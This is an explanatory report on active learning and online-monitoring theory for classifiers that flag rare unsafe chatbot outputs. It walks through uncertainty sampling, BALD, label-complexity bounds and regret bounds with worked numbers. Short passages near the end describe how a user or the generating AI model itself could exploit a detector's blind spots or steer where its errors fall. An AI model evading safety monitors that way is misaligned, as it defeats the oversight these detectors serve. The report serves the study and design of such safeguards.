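# Active learning for classifiers that detect rare unsafe outputs when uncertainty estimates are unreliable

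## What is active learning, and why are rare unsafe outputs hard to learn?

Active learning is a branch of machine learning in which a partly trained model helps decide which examples people label next. Ordinary supervised learning uses a fixed set of labelled examples, often a random sample. Active learning alternates between labelling and training, so that each new label goes to an item that looks likely to improve the model. This is useful because unlabelled data is often nearly free, while labelling is expensive. According to *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2010), marking every phoneme in a speech recording can take 400 times as long as the recording lasts, and marking genes and diseases in biomedical text usually requires a biologist with a PhD.

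The items are the outputs of an AI system, such as a chatbot's replies, and the model in training is a classifier that estimates the probability that each reply is unsafe. The operator's policy determines what counts as unsafe, which might include working instructions for a weapon or encouragement of self-harm. To label a reply, someone has to read it and check it against that policy. Much of the difficulty arises because nearly all the replies that person reads will be harmless.

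### The labelling loop

Lewis and Gale (1994), in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, set out a loop that later work still follows. Suppose a team has a pool of a million unlabelled replies, a seed set of 100 labelled ones and money for 2,000 more labels. One round then runs like this:

1. The team trains the classifier on all the labels it has.
2. The classifier scores every reply in the pool, giving each a probability p of being unsafe.
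3. A selection rule (the usual term is query strategy) picks a batch from the pool on the strength of those scores, say 100 replies.
4. Annotators read the 100 replies and mark each one safe or unsafe.
5. The team moves the batch from the pool into the training set and trains again.

After 20 rounds the labelling budget is spent, and the last classifier is deployed. *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (Silcock and Löwe, 2026) writes the budget as B labels, bought in batches of b over T = B/b rounds. Each round adds a new batch Q to the labelled set L, so L(t+1) = L(t) ∪ Q(t+1). Random sampling follows the same steps but ignores the scores in step 3, which makes it the natural baseline. Lewis and Gale thought a batch of one was ideal but accepted larger batches because scoring a whole collection takes time.

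Settles uses a toy example to show why choosing which examples to label can help. He draws 400 points from two overlapping clusters, one per class, and fits a straight boundary between them. With 30 randomly chosen labels, the boundary is badly tilted and classifies 70% of the remaining points correctly. With 30 labels on points near the current boundary, it classifies 90% correctly. The gap was smaller on real text: after 30 labels, a classifier separating baseball posts from hockey posts reached 81% accuracy with active learning and 73% with random sampling. Both datasets were split evenly between their two classes, unlike data in which unsafe outputs are rare.

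The loop above assumes that the whole pool is stored and that the selection rule can compare every item with every other. In the stream setting, outputs arrive one at a time, and the system must either send each one to an annotator or pass over it for good. A simple rule queries any output whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold. Another queries at random, with a higher probability for more informative outputs. A more principled rule queries an output only if two classifiers that both fit every label so far would give it different labels. All of these rules must decide before later outputs arrive, so a threshold that is too loose can use up the labelling budget before more informative outputs appear. Live moderation produces a stream, but an operator can turn it back into a pool by storing a day's outputs and ranking them overnight. The stream setting matters most where storage is impossible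 or the decision cannot wait.

### Scoring uncertainty

The most common selection rule is uncertainty sampling, which picks the items the classifier is least sure about. Uncertainty can be measured in several ways. Let P(y|x) be the probability that the classifier assigns to label y for item x, and let y₁ and y₂ be its most and second most probable labels for x.

- Least confidence: 1 − P(y₁|x). Pick the item with the largest value.
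- Margin: P(y₁|x) − P(y₂|x). Pick the item with the smallest value.
- Entropy: −Σ P(y|x) log P(y|x), summing over all the labels. Pick the item with the largest value.

With three or more labels, margin, least confidence and entropy can rank items differently. Suppose one item has label probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and another has 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The first is more uncertain by margin because its top two labels tie. The second is more uncertain by least confidence and entropy because its probability is more spread out.

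With only two labels, safe and unsafe, the disagreement disappears, as Settles points out. If p is the probability of unsafe, then the other label has probability 1 − p, and everything depends on how far p lies from 0.5. Least confidence becomes 0.5 − |p − 0.5|. Margin becomes 2|p − 0.5|. Entropy becomes −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), a symmetric curve that peaks at p = 0.5 and falls steadily on both sides. So each rule puts the items in order of their distance from 0.5, nearest first. Four replies make the point:

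| Score p | Least confidence | Margin | Entropy (bits) | Rank under every rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.88 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.47 | 3 |
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.14 | 4 |

For a safe/unsafe detector, then, the choice among these formulas makes no difference, and a result for one applies to all. A reply's place in the queue depends only on p, so it matters whether p is meaningful.

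Lewis and Gale used a slight variant of uncertainty sampling that takes half of each batch from just above 0.5 and half from just below. They tested it on Associated Press headlines, with ten topics that each made up between 0.07% and 0.49% of the training collection. Each run started with three examples of the topic and added four labels in each of 249 rounds, for about 1,000 labels in all. In the best case, uncertainty sampling needed 500 times fewer labels than random sampling to reach the same quality. The classifier was a word-count model from 1994, but the result shows why people hoped active learning would suit rare classes in particular.

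### Ambiguous items and unfamiliar items

A classifier can give a reply a score of 0.5 for two different reasons. One is that the reply is ambiguous. A list of household chemicals nobody should mix is a safety warning, but someone could also use it as a recipe, so two careful annotators might label it differently. More labels of the same kind will not resolve that ambiguity. The other reason is that the classifier has had almost no similar examples to learn from, as with a reply in a language that barely appears in the training set. In that case, a few labels might fix the problem.

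The first case is called aleatoric uncertainty, and the second epistemic uncertainty. *JUCAL* (2026) defines aleatoric uncertainty as what would remain for someone who knew the true distribution of labels perfectly, and epistemic uncertainty as the lack of knowledge that should shrink as training data grows. It adds that extra information about each item can reduce even the "irreducible" aleatoric part. For example, showing the classifier the user's question along with the chatbot's reply might make the chemicals case clear.

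Uncertainty sampling spends labels on both sorts of item without distinction. An older idea, query by committee, trains several models on the same labels and picks the items on which their votes split. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, gave that idea a precise form, Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, or BALD. Instead of one classifier, BALD works with a probability distribution over the classifier's parameters θ, given the labels D so far. Its score for an item x is

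BALD(x) = H[y | x, D] − E[ H[y | x, θ] ]

where H is entropy and E is the average over versions of the classifier drawn from that distribution. The first term is the entropy of the averaged prediction. The second is the average entropy of the individual predictions. An item scores high when the versions taken together are unsure and each version alone is confident, which can only happen if they contradict one another.

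Suppose there are four versions of the classifier. On the chemicals reply, all four give 0.5. The averaged prediction is 0.5, with an entropy of 1 bit, and each version also has an entropy of 1 bit, so the BALD score is 0. On the reply in the unfamiliar language, two versions give 0.95 and two give 0.05. The average is again 0.5, with 1 bit of entropy, but each version alone has only about 0.29 bits, so the BALD score is about 0.71. Uncertainty sampling on the averaged prediction ranks the two replies equally, while BALD selects only the second for annotation. Houlsby and colleagues developed BALD partly to fix a known problem in classification, where selecting by entropy alone can keep choosing points near the boundary or in noisy regions even though more labels there teach the classifier little.

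A large neural network has too many parameters to compute an exact distribution over them, so researchers use approximations. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning with Image Data* (Gal, Islam and Ghahramani, 2017) uses dropout, which switches off a random part of the network on each pass. Running the same image through the network many times with dropout on gives many slightly different predictions, which stand in for those of the sampled versions. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, BALD needed 335 labelled images to reach 5% error, against 835 for random sampling. Plain entropy, computed on the same averaged predictions, needed 355. Nearly all the gain over random sampling therefore came from using uncertainty to choose images, and separating the two kinds of uncertainty added little, perhaps because few handwritten digits are truly ambiguous. Unsafe outputs are less clear-cut than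 digits, so this result is weak evidence about how the methods would perform on them.

In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) show that BALD only estimates how much uncertainty would vanish with unlimited data, and that the estimate can be badly off. They suggest treating the score as a rough measure of how much the next label would narrow down the parameters. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) argues that narrowing down the parameters does not necessarily improve the predictions that matter, because BALD ignores which inputs the classifier will face in use. *BatchBALD* (2019) notes that BALD was designed to retrain the classifier after every label, but that applications usually select the b highest-scoring items at once. This selection ignores similarity between items, so a batch may contain a hundred near-copies of one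 high-scoring reply.

BALD can miss a kind of unsafe reply because the sampled versions of the model all learn from the same labels. If none of those labels covers that kind, every version may confidently classify such replies as safe. The versions would then agree, so BALD would not prioritize those replies for labeling.

### Measuring a detector when almost everything is safe

Prevalence, written π, is the share of all outputs that are unsafe. At π = 1%, a classifier that labels every output safe is 99% accurate but catches nothing. At π = 0.1%, its accuracy is 99.9%. Accuracy is therefore close to worthless here, and can even rank a useful detector below one that labels everything safe.

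A hypothetical detector screens 100,000 outputs, of which 1,000 are unsafe. It flags 2,400 outputs, and 800 of those are unsafe. Recall, the share of unsafe outputs that it flags, is 800/1,000, or 80%. Precision, the share of flagged outputs that are unsafe, is 800/2,400, or 33%. The detector makes 1,800 mistakes (200 misses and 1,600 false alarms), so its accuracy is 98.2%, lower than the 99% it would get by flagging nothing.

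There is a trade-off between recall and precision, since a lower threshold for flagging catches more unsafe outputs but also raises more false alarms. F1 combines them in one number, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either is low. Here it is 0.47. F1 weights misses and false alarms equally, which an operator may not want. Silcock and Löwe also warn that the most common kinds of target item dominate F1, so a classifier can have a good F1 and still fail almost completely on a less common kind.

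Precision also depends on prevalence. If prevalence falls to 0.1% while the detector keeps the same 80% recall and the same rate of false alarms among safe outputs, it catches 80 of the 100 unsafe outputs and raises about 1,615 false alarms. Its precision drops from 33% to about 5%. Precision measured on a test set that is half unsafe outputs is therefore a very poor guide to precision on live traffic.

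All of these measures concern the final decision to flag or not. Calibration concerns the score behind it. A classifier is well calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies: of all the outputs that it scores at 0.8, 80% should turn out unsafe. Bui, Maifeld-Carucci and Liu (2025), in *Calibrated Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning*, observe that deep neural networks often fail this test. The usual summary is expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, sort the outputs into score ranges (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on), then take

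ECE = Σ (n_m / n) × |average score in range m − share unsafe in range m|

where n_m is the number of outputs in range m and n is the total. A value of 0 means that scores and frequencies agree in every range.

A well-calibrated classifier can still be a poor detector. At 1% prevalence, a classifier that scores every output at exactly 0.01 has an ECE of 0 but cannot distinguish unsafe outputs from safe ones. A low ECE can also hide large errors on the flagged outputs. Suppose the detector above gives its 2,400 flagged outputs an average score of 0.8, when only a third of them are unsafe, and gives the other 97,600 an average of 0.002, which is almost exactly right. The scores on flagged outputs are too high by an average of 47 percentage points, but those outputs are only 2.4% of the total, so the ECE is about 0.011, which many people would consider excellent.

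### The price of random labels

The alternative to active learning is to label outputs at random, which finds few unsafe examples when they are rare. Labeling 1,000 random outputs yields, on average, about ten unsafe examples at 1% prevalence and about one at 0.1%. At 1% the count will usually fall between 4 and 16, and at 0.1% there is a better than one-in-three chance of finding none. Lewis and Gale similarly noted that if a topic occurs once in 1,000 texts, a random sample of 500 will usually contain no examples of it. A team that wants 100 unsafe examples should expect to label 10,000 outputs at 1% prevalence and 100,000 at 0.1%. At thirty seconds per output, the larger job takes more than 800 hours. If "unsafe" covers ten equally common kinds of harm, the 100 examples will include only about ten of each.

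Active learning could help with this, but it faces three difficulties that tend to make each other worse. First, early classifiers have only a handful of unsafe examples to learn from, and someone has to find those by other means before active learning can start. Second, wrong labels do unusual damage when the class is small. If annotators mislabel just 1% of what they read, then in a random sample at 1% prevalence about half of the "unsafe" labels will be on safe outputs. Third, the classifier's confidence, which determines what people label next, is hard to trust when it is based on so few examples. Lewis and Gale thought that getting usable measures of certainty from very few examples was perhaps the hardest requirement of their method. They also noted that the probability of a rare class is hard to estimate, and harder still when the training set is not a random sample, as in active learning.

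## How many labels can active learning save in theory?

An algorithm's label complexity is the number of labels it needs to reach a stated error ε with a stated probability. The error is the share of all outputs that the classifier gets wrong, including both misses and false alarms. Theorists measure the saving by comparing the label complexity of active learning with that of passive learning, in which people label a random sample. They usually don't count the unlabelled outputs that an algorithm uses. The saving depends heavily on how common the unsafe class is.

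### A threshold on a line

Suppose each output has one known feature, a number between 0 and 1, and every output with a number above some unknown cutoff is unsafe. The outputs are spread evenly over this range, and the labels contain no errors. The only task is to find the cutoff.

When the examples to label are chosen at random, the cutoff must lie between the highest safe example and the lowest unsafe one. After m labels that gap is about 2/m wide on average, so halving the error takes twice as many labels. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) states that passive learning needs Ω(1/ε) labels to reach error ε, which means at least some constant times 1/ε.

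Active learning can use binary search instead of labeling outputs at random. *Activized Learning* (Hanneke, 2011) describes a procedure that sorts the pool, labels the output in the middle, discards the half whose labels follow from that one, and repeats. n labels are enough for a pool of 2^(n−1) outputs, so 11 labels are enough for 1,024 outputs and 21 for just over a million. Reaching an error of 0.001 therefore takes on the order of 1,000 random labels, or about ten chosen by binary search.

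### A short interval on the line

Now suppose the unsafe outputs occupy a short interval somewhere on the line, with safe outputs on both sides, and make up a share π of all outputs. Binary search fails at the first step, because a safe label in the middle rules out only the intervals that contain that point. It doesn't show whether the unsafe interval lies to the left or to the right.

Someone therefore has to find one unsafe output before the search can start. The chance that k randomly chosen outputs include no unsafe ones is (1 − π)^k. At a prevalence π of 0.1%, finding the first unsafe output takes 1,000 labels on average, and a 95% chance of finding one takes about 3,000. Sweeping along the line in steps just shorter than the interval would take up to 1,000 labels, so choosing which outputs to label reduces the number needed by only a small factor.

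After that, one binary search finds the left end of the interval and another finds the right end, using about 15 labels each for a total error of 0.0001. Hanneke's algorithm for intervals uses half its label budget on randomly chosen examples. If they are all safe, it returns "everything is safe". Otherwise, it runs the two searches.

Active learning uses nearly all its labels to find the first unsafe example. Random labelling needs on the order of 1/ε = 10,000 labels for the same error, so active learning reduces the number of labels by a factor of roughly π/ε, which is 10 here. For the threshold, the factor at the same ε would be about 700.

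The target error ε must be well below the prevalence π to guarantee high recall. At 0.1% prevalence, a classifier that calls every output safe meets a target of ε = 0.001 without any labels. Since all the errors could be missed unsafe outputs, an error of ε guarantees a recall of only 1 − ε/π. At this prevalence, ε = 0.0005 guarantees 50% recall, ε = 0.0001 guarantees 90%, and ε = 0.00001 guarantees 99%.

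Dasgupta proved in 2005 that active learning is essentially no better than passive learning for intervals in the worst case, which occurs when the interval is about as small as ε. Then 1/π is about equal to 1/ε, and finding one unsafe example takes so many labels that it cancels out the savings from binary search. Hanneke and Yang (2014), in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*, add that most classifier families of interest to theorists seem to share this problem.

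Balcan, Hanneke and Vaughan later proved a seemingly opposite result. For any fixed data distribution and any passive algorithm, there is an active algorithm that eventually needs fewer labels for every nontrivial target. The family of classifiers must have a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way (1 for thresholds, 2 for intervals). Their algorithm depended on the data distribution, and Hanneke's 2011 work removed that dependence.

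The results are compatible because they cover different cases. Dasgupta's is about the hardest interval for a fixed target error ε, while the later ones are about a fixed interval as ε shrinks towards zero, far below the prevalence π. A team whose target error is close to the prevalence is in Dasgupta's situation and should expect active learning to save few labels.

The optimistic results also don't count the labels needed to verify that a classifier is good. Suppose an algorithm labels 3,000 random outputs, finds them all safe and returns "everything is safe". That classifier might be perfect, but the algorithm cannot tell from these labels whether unsafe outputs are absent or very rare. Hanneke reports that when an interval contains no outputs, finding a good classifier and confirming that it is good takes essentially as many labels as passive learning.

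### When one unsafe example is not enough

Real classifiers use hundreds or thousands of features, and with that many, the first unsafe example may reveal very little about the next. *Active Learning of General Halfspaces* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma, 2025) studies outputs that follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution in d dimensions, where a flat boundary cuts off a rare class that makes up a fraction p of the outputs (π in this report). If the boundary splits the data evenly, about d log(1/ε) labels suffice, as in a many-dimensional version of binary search. For a rare class, about 1/p extra labels might still have been enough, as they are in one dimension.

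Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that for any algorithm that requests fewer than about d/(p log m) labels, where d is the number of dimensions, p is the prevalence of unsafe outputs and m is the pool size, there is some decision boundary on which its error exceeds p/2 at least two-thirds of the time. An error of p/2 is a very loose target, since a classifier can meet it while missing half the unsafe outputs. With 100 dimensions, 0.1% prevalence and a pool of a million, the formula gives about 7,000 labels before constants and smaller factors. Passive learning is not much worse than active learning in this setting.

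This is because randomly drawn points in many dimensions are almost at right angles to one another, so no other output in the pool is much like the first unsafe one. Finding the second takes roughly another 1/p labels, and so does finding the third. The average of the unsafe examples points in the right direction only after about d of them have been found. A large enough pool would contain outputs similar to the first unsafe one, but the size needed grows exponentially with d.

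Gaussian data is probably a pessimistic model of unsafe text. Replies that explain how to make the same weapon have words and structure in common, so finding one can help find others. The theorem is better evidence about unsafe outputs that have little in common, where finding one does little to help find the rest.

The same paper shows that the number of labels needed falls to about min(1/p, 1/ε) plus d times a power of log(1/ε) if the algorithm can construct any input and have it labeled, instead of choosing from a pool. If an existing dataset also supplies a few random examples of the rare class, the first term disappears. This supports the common practice of starting from known unsafe examples, but the proof assumes that those examples are random draws from the class and that the algorithm can construct inputs. For a chatbot, the constructed inputs might be replies that no model would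 ever produce.

### Labelling only where classifiers disagree

Hanneke's two-search algorithm works only for intervals. A more general method goes back to Cohn, Atlas and Ladner in 1994, and theorists call it CAL after them. It turns the rule about conflicting classifiers, mentioned earlier for streams, into a full algorithm:

1. Start with every classifier in some chosen family, such as all intervals.
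2. Take the next unlabelled output.
3. Check whether any two of the remaining classifiers give it different labels.
4. If they do, request its label and discard every classifier that gets it wrong.
5. If they all agree, request nothing, because the earlier labels already determine the answer.
6. Continue until the budget runs out, then return any classifier that remains.

The region of disagreement is the set of outputs on which the remaining classifiers conflict, and CAL saves labels only as that region shrinks. For a threshold, the region is the gap between the highest safe example and the lowest unsafe one, and it shrinks quickly. For an interval, the region covers all the unlabelled outputs until the first unsafe example is found, because a tiny interval could still contain any one of them. Until then, CAL therefore labels every output it receives, as random sampling would.

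The disagreement coefficient, θ, measures how fast the region shrinks. (The letter also stood for a classifier's parameters in the BALD formula, but the two are unrelated.) Let f be the correct classifier, and take all the classifiers in the family that differ from f on at most a share r of outputs. Let D(r) be the share of outputs on which at least two of them conflict. Then

θ = the largest value of D(r)/r over all r > ε, or 1 if that is larger.

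For a threshold on evenly spread outputs, the classifiers within r of the truth have cutoffs up to r away on either side. They disagree over a region of width 2r, and dividing by r gives θ = 2. For an interval, when r is below π, each end can move by up to r in either direction, so the region has width 4r and the ratio is 4. Once r reaches π, the set also includes classifiers that replace the true interval with a tiny one anywhere else, so the region covers the whole line and the ratio is 1/π. Hanneke's value for intervals is therefore the larger of 1/π and 4, which is 1,000 at 0.1% prevalence.

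*Agnostic Multi-Group Active Learning* (2023) notes that θ is at most 1/ε and often far smaller. θ is of order √d for flat boundaries through the centre of a sphere in d dimensions, with data spread evenly over its surface. These boundaries divide the data in half, so the 1/π problem does not arise.

With error-free labels, CAL needs on the order of θ log²(1/ε) labels. That is very few when θ = 2, but when θ = 1/π it is the number needed to find one unsafe example, multiplied by logarithmic factors. Hanneke also proves that CAL's dependence on θ is unavoidable in general, so a better bound needs a different algorithm.

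Nobody can list all the neural networks that fit a set of labels, so CAL is mostly useful for proofs. Query by committee is a practical version that uses only a few models. Those models can easily give an output the same label when other networks that fit the labels would not, and then the guarantee no longer applies.

### When no classifier is perfect

CAL discards a classifier after a single mistake, so one mislabelled output can permanently eliminate the best classifier. Agnostic active learning drops the assumption that some classifier fits every label. If ν is the lowest error that any classifier in the family achieves, the goal is an error of at most ν + ε, so ε is now the excess over ν. Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford started this area in 2006 with A², a version of CAL that tolerates noise.

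We can roughly estimate how many randomly chosen examples must be labelled to tell two classifiers apart. Suppose both have error rates near ν, and the rates differ by ε. On n labelled examples, their numbers of mistakes differ by about nε, while chance moves each number by about √(nν). The difference exceeds the chance variation once n is larger than about ν/ε².

An agnostic version of CAL examines the same number of outputs, on the order of ν/ε², but requests labels only for those in the region of disagreement. Good classifiers differ from the best one on about a fraction ν of outputs, so by the definition of θ, this region contains at most about a fraction θν of outputs. The algorithm therefore requests on the order of θν²/ε² labels.

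Now suppose that annotators mislabel one output in 1,000 at random, and that the unsafe interval also contains one output in 1,000. Then ν = π = 0.001 and θ = 1,000. For a target of ε = 0.0001, a tenth of the prevalence, random labelling needs 0.001/0.0001² = 100,000 labels. The disagreement-based bound is 1,000 × 0.001²/0.0001², which is also 100,000. Both figures leave out constants and logarithms, but the guaranteed saving has almost vanished. Because θν = 1, the region of disagreement covers all outputs. Putting such a small interval in the wrong place adds only about 0.1 percentage points to the error, no more than the noise does, so the algorithm cannot rule out any location without many labels.

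For nearly twenty years, every general bound of this kind included θ or something like it. In 2025, Hanneke's *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* removed it from the leading term. For every family of classifiers, the leading term in the number of labels his algorithm needs is of order ν²/ε², which is smaller than the one for passive learning by a factor proportional to ν. This is consistent with an older lower bound. According to *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* (2010), an algorithm that examines n outputs must label on the order of νn of them in the worst case. The table compares the formulas at π = 0.001 and ε = 0.0001, ignoring constant factors.

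| Best achievable error ν | Random labelling, ν/ε² | Disagreement-based bound, θν²/ε² | Leading term from 2025, ν²/ε² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 10,000 |

The first two entries in the last column are leading terms, which describe how the number of labels grows as ε approaches zero with everything else fixed. They are smaller than the total number needed, because finding even one unsafe output takes about 1,000 labels. At realistic values of ε, the remaining terms can be larger than the leading term, and for a rare class they must include the labels used to find the first example.

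The bottom row may be the closest to real moderation, where careful annotators can easily disagree about 1% of outputs. There the disagreement-based bound is higher than the number of labels random labelling needs, so it guarantees no saving, while the 2025 term suggests a saving of up to a hundredfold. Noise and rarity together therefore no longer rule out a large saving in theory. But the new result concerns the number of labels that the best possible algorithm needs, and uncertainty sampling with a neural network may need many more. Better bounds also exist under assumptions about where the wrong labels fall, such as the Massart and Tsybakov noise conditions.

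### What theorists have proved about uncertainty sampling

CAL and its successors keep track of every classifier that could still be right, while uncertainty sampling relies on the scores of a single classifier. There is much less theory about uncertainty sampling, and most of it covers linear models.

Raj and Bach (2021), in *Convergence of Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning*, analyse a version for streams. The classifier computes a raw score s for each output, which is positive for one class, negative for the other and zero on the boundary. The algorithm then requests a label with probability

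1/(1 + μ|s|)

where μ is a setting that the user chooses. With μ = 1, an output on the boundary always gets a label, and one with a score of 9 gets a label one time in ten. After each label the algorithm makes a small correction to the classifier, provided the output was on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it.

Raj and Bach assume that some linear classifier separates the two classes perfectly, with a margin between them. The expected error then falls at a rate of O(1/n), the same rate as for labelling every output. Here n is the number of outputs the algorithm has seen, labelled or not. The expected number of labels is the sum of the probabilities above, which can be much smaller than n if most outputs lie far from the boundary, but the theorem does not determine how much smaller. With noisy data, the bound on the expected error becomes O(1/n) + O(η), where η measures the noise.

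Like any other bound on the overall error, this guarantee is informative for a rare class only once it drops below π, which never happens if the O(η) term is larger than π. However, the algorithm gives every output some chance of being labeled. Even an unsafe reply that the classifier confidently scores as safe, at −9, has a one-in-ten chance. The more common practice of ranking the pool and labeling the most uncertain items gives such a reply no chance until its score changes, so the theorem does not apply to that practice.

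Mussmann and Liang, as summarised by Raj and Bach, offered an explanation of why uncertainty sampling can beat random sampling. Ordinary training minimises a smooth substitute for the error rate, such as the logistic loss, because the error rate itself is hard to optimise. Mussmann and Liang showed that training on items close to the boundary amounts to taking steps that reduce the error rate directly. They did not prove that these steps lead to a good classifier. Raj and Bach attribute this partly to the error rate not being convex, which means that a method that only moves downhill can get stuck at a poor solution. With a rare class, the classifier that flags nothing is an obvious candidate for such a solution, because its error is already only π.

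Țifrea, Clarysse and Yang (2022), in *Margin-based sampling in high dimensions*, prove that when the number of features is large, training logistic regression on the items closest to the boundary gives a worse classifier than training on randomly chosen items. This holds even if the data has no noise and the items are the ones closest to the ideal boundary, which is unknown in practice, so bad early scores cannot be the explanation. One plausible explanation is that items near the boundary are nearly identical along the direction that separates the classes, so their labels carry little information about that direction, while the many other features let the classifier fit accidental patterns. The proof indicates that the effect gets worse as the classes get closer together, and experiments on 20 high-dimensional datasets, from finance to histology, supported this.

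The result does not depend on the unsafe class being rare, so it is a separate reason for doubt. It does not show that random sampling is better at 0.1% prevalence, where a random sample may contain no unsafe examples to learn from.

Most theoretical work of this kind assumes an ideal starting classifier or trains one on separate data that does not count towards the labelling budget. Cui and Lu (2026), in *Asymptotic Theory of Iterated Empirical Risk Minimization, with Applications to Active Learning*, include the seed set, the labelled data used to train the starting classifier, in the budget. Suppose a team has 10,000 unlabelled outputs and can pay for 2,000 labels. It labels 500 outputs as the seed set, trains a first classifier on them, uses that classifier to pick the other 1,500 near the boundary, and trains the final classifier on all 2,000. Cui and Lu derive the exact error of the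 final classifier for linear models on data from a mixture of Gaussian clusters, in the limit where the numbers of examples and features grow in proportion.

For a fixed budget, they find that the seed set has a best size. If it is too small, the first classifier picks badly, and if it is too large, few labels remain for the items the classifier picks. As the seed set grows, the error can fall, rise and then fall again. The trade-off also appeared in a test on real data, where the task was to diagnose pneumonia from chest X-rays.

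The trade-off is much harsher when unsafe outputs are rare. At 0.1% prevalence, a random seed set of 500 outputs will usually contain no unsafe example, as Lewis and Gale noted. We therefore can't choose the split based on what works best for a roughly balanced problem, because random labeling could use up most of the budget before uncertainty sampling begins.

### Where the remaining errors fall

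All these bounds limit the average error, which can be low even when a classifier fails completely on one kind of output. The alignment team at UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a version of this problem in its research agenda. The team hopes to prove success rates of 1 − ε for training AI systems to be honest by having them debate. Standard learning theory treats the ε failures as if they fell at random over the data, but in the worst case for safety, an advanced model controls where they fall.

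A detector with a low overall error rate can still miss every unsafe output of one kind. In a million outputs at 0.1% prevalence, 1,000 are unsafe, and an error rate of 0.0001 allows 100 mistakes. If all 100 are misses, spread proportionally across the kinds of unsafe output, the detector catches 90% of each kind. But if weapon instructions make up 100 of the 1,000, a detector that misses all of them and makes no other mistakes has the same error rate.

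That would be serious even if nobody knew about it, but someone who did could produce more of what the detector misses. A tenfold increase in weapon instructions would raise the error from 0.0001 to about 0.001. This wouldn't contradict the theorem, which assumes that future outputs come from the same distribution as the pool. A user looking for jailbreaks could cause such a shift, and so could the model that writes the outputs, which is closer to UK AISI's concern.

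Uncertainty sampling could make the classifier easier to exploit, because a kind of unsafe output that scores as clearly safe can stay unlabelled for many rounds. Anyone who can see the scores, or guess them from what gets blocked, can use them to look for such outputs.

UK AISI lists "it is enough for the system to be right most of the time" among the claims that a developer would have to defend, and relying on an average-error bound seems to require the same defence. A partial remedy is to set separate error targets for groups of outputs, such as one for each kind of harm. Weapon instructions, for example, would get their own guarantee only if someone had defined them as a group. *Agnostic Multi-Group Active Learning* takes this approach, and its analysis uses the largest θ of any group. For a rare kind of harm within general traffic, θ may again be close to one over the harm's prevalence,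 so the hardest group can largely determine the number of labels needed.

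## What do regret bounds promise when outputs arrive one at a time?

Regret bounds limit only how much worse the monitor does than the best rule in a fixed set. They hold for any sequence of outputs, including one designed to fool the monitor, whereas the bounds on label complexity hold only if future outputs come from the same distribution as the pool.

The monitor sees T outputs, one at a time. It flags or passes each one, and then it can pay a person for the true label. Let c_M be the cost of a miss, c_F the cost of a false alarm and c_Q the cost of a label. The monitor's loss is

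loss = c_M × misses + c_F × false alarms

and its regret is this loss minus the loss that the best single rule in the set would have had on the same outputs. A rule here could be a classifier with a particular threshold.

Suppose the monitor misses 300 unsafe outputs and raises 2,000 false alarms, while the best rule in the set would have missed 200 and raised 1,500. If every error counts as 1, the regret is 2,300 − 1,700 = 600. If a miss counts as 100 and a false alarm as 1, the regret is 32,000 − 21,500 = 10,500. A monitor with zero regret can still be a poor detector, because every rule in the set might miss the same weapon instructions.

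Each label costs the operator c_Q. Theorists usually bound the regret and the number of labels separately. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues do so in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) because it is unclear how to weigh the two against each other.

### What a fixed number of labels guarantees

Helmbold and Panizza proposed the problem of label-efficient prediction, in which the learner sees the true answer only when it asks, and may not ask often. Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz (2005), in *Minimizing regret with label efficient prediction*, found matching upper and lower bounds for it. When every error costs 1, the regret with N rules and m labels is of order

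T√(2 ln N / m)

A standard algorithm called Hedge, adapted to a limited number of labels, shows where this comes from:

1. Give all N rules the same weight.
2. For each output, pick a rule at random in proportion to the weights, and do what it says.
3. With probability m/T, request the label.
4. If a label arrives, reduce the weight of every rule that got this output wrong. Otherwise change nothing.

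When Hedge sees every label, its regret over m outputs is at most about √(2m ln N). If those m outputs are a random sample of all T outputs, its regret over all T is about T/m times as large. Plaut and colleagues prove more generally that an algorithm with regret at most R(m) on m fully labelled outputs can be converted into one with regret at most (T/m) × R(m) over all T outputs when it sees only m random labels on average.

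With a million outputs, 1,000 rules and 10,000 labels, the regret on the labelled outputs is at most about 372. Multiplying by 100 to cover all the outputs gives a regret of about 37,000 errors. That figure omits a constant factor, which is 2 in *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* (2024), so the bound there would be about 74,000.

At 0.1% prevalence, only 1,000 of the million outputs are unsafe, so a rule that never flags anything makes just 1,000 errors. A monitor could miss all 1,000 unsafe outputs, flag 36,000 harmless ones, and still satisfy the smaller bound, so the bound doesn't guarantee that the monitor will detect anything unsafe.

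Collecting more labels doesn't help much. The bound falls below the number of unsafe outputs, πT, only when the number of labels, m, exceeds 2 ln N / π². This threshold doesn't depend on T, so it is the same however long the monitor runs. It is about 138,000 labels at 1% prevalence and 13.8 million at 0.1%. The monitor in the example could label all one million of its outputs and still have too few labels.

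The bound is much lower if one of the 1,000 rules is perfect. A learner that sees every label can then find that rule with at most log₂ 1,000, or about ten, mistakes by following the majority of the rules that have not yet made an error. With 10,000 random labels, the result of Plaut and colleagues turns this into a bound of 100 × 10 = 1,000 errors, which is still no better than never flagging anything. The bound is this high because those labels include only about ten unsafe outputs, and the learner may need all ten to find the right rule.

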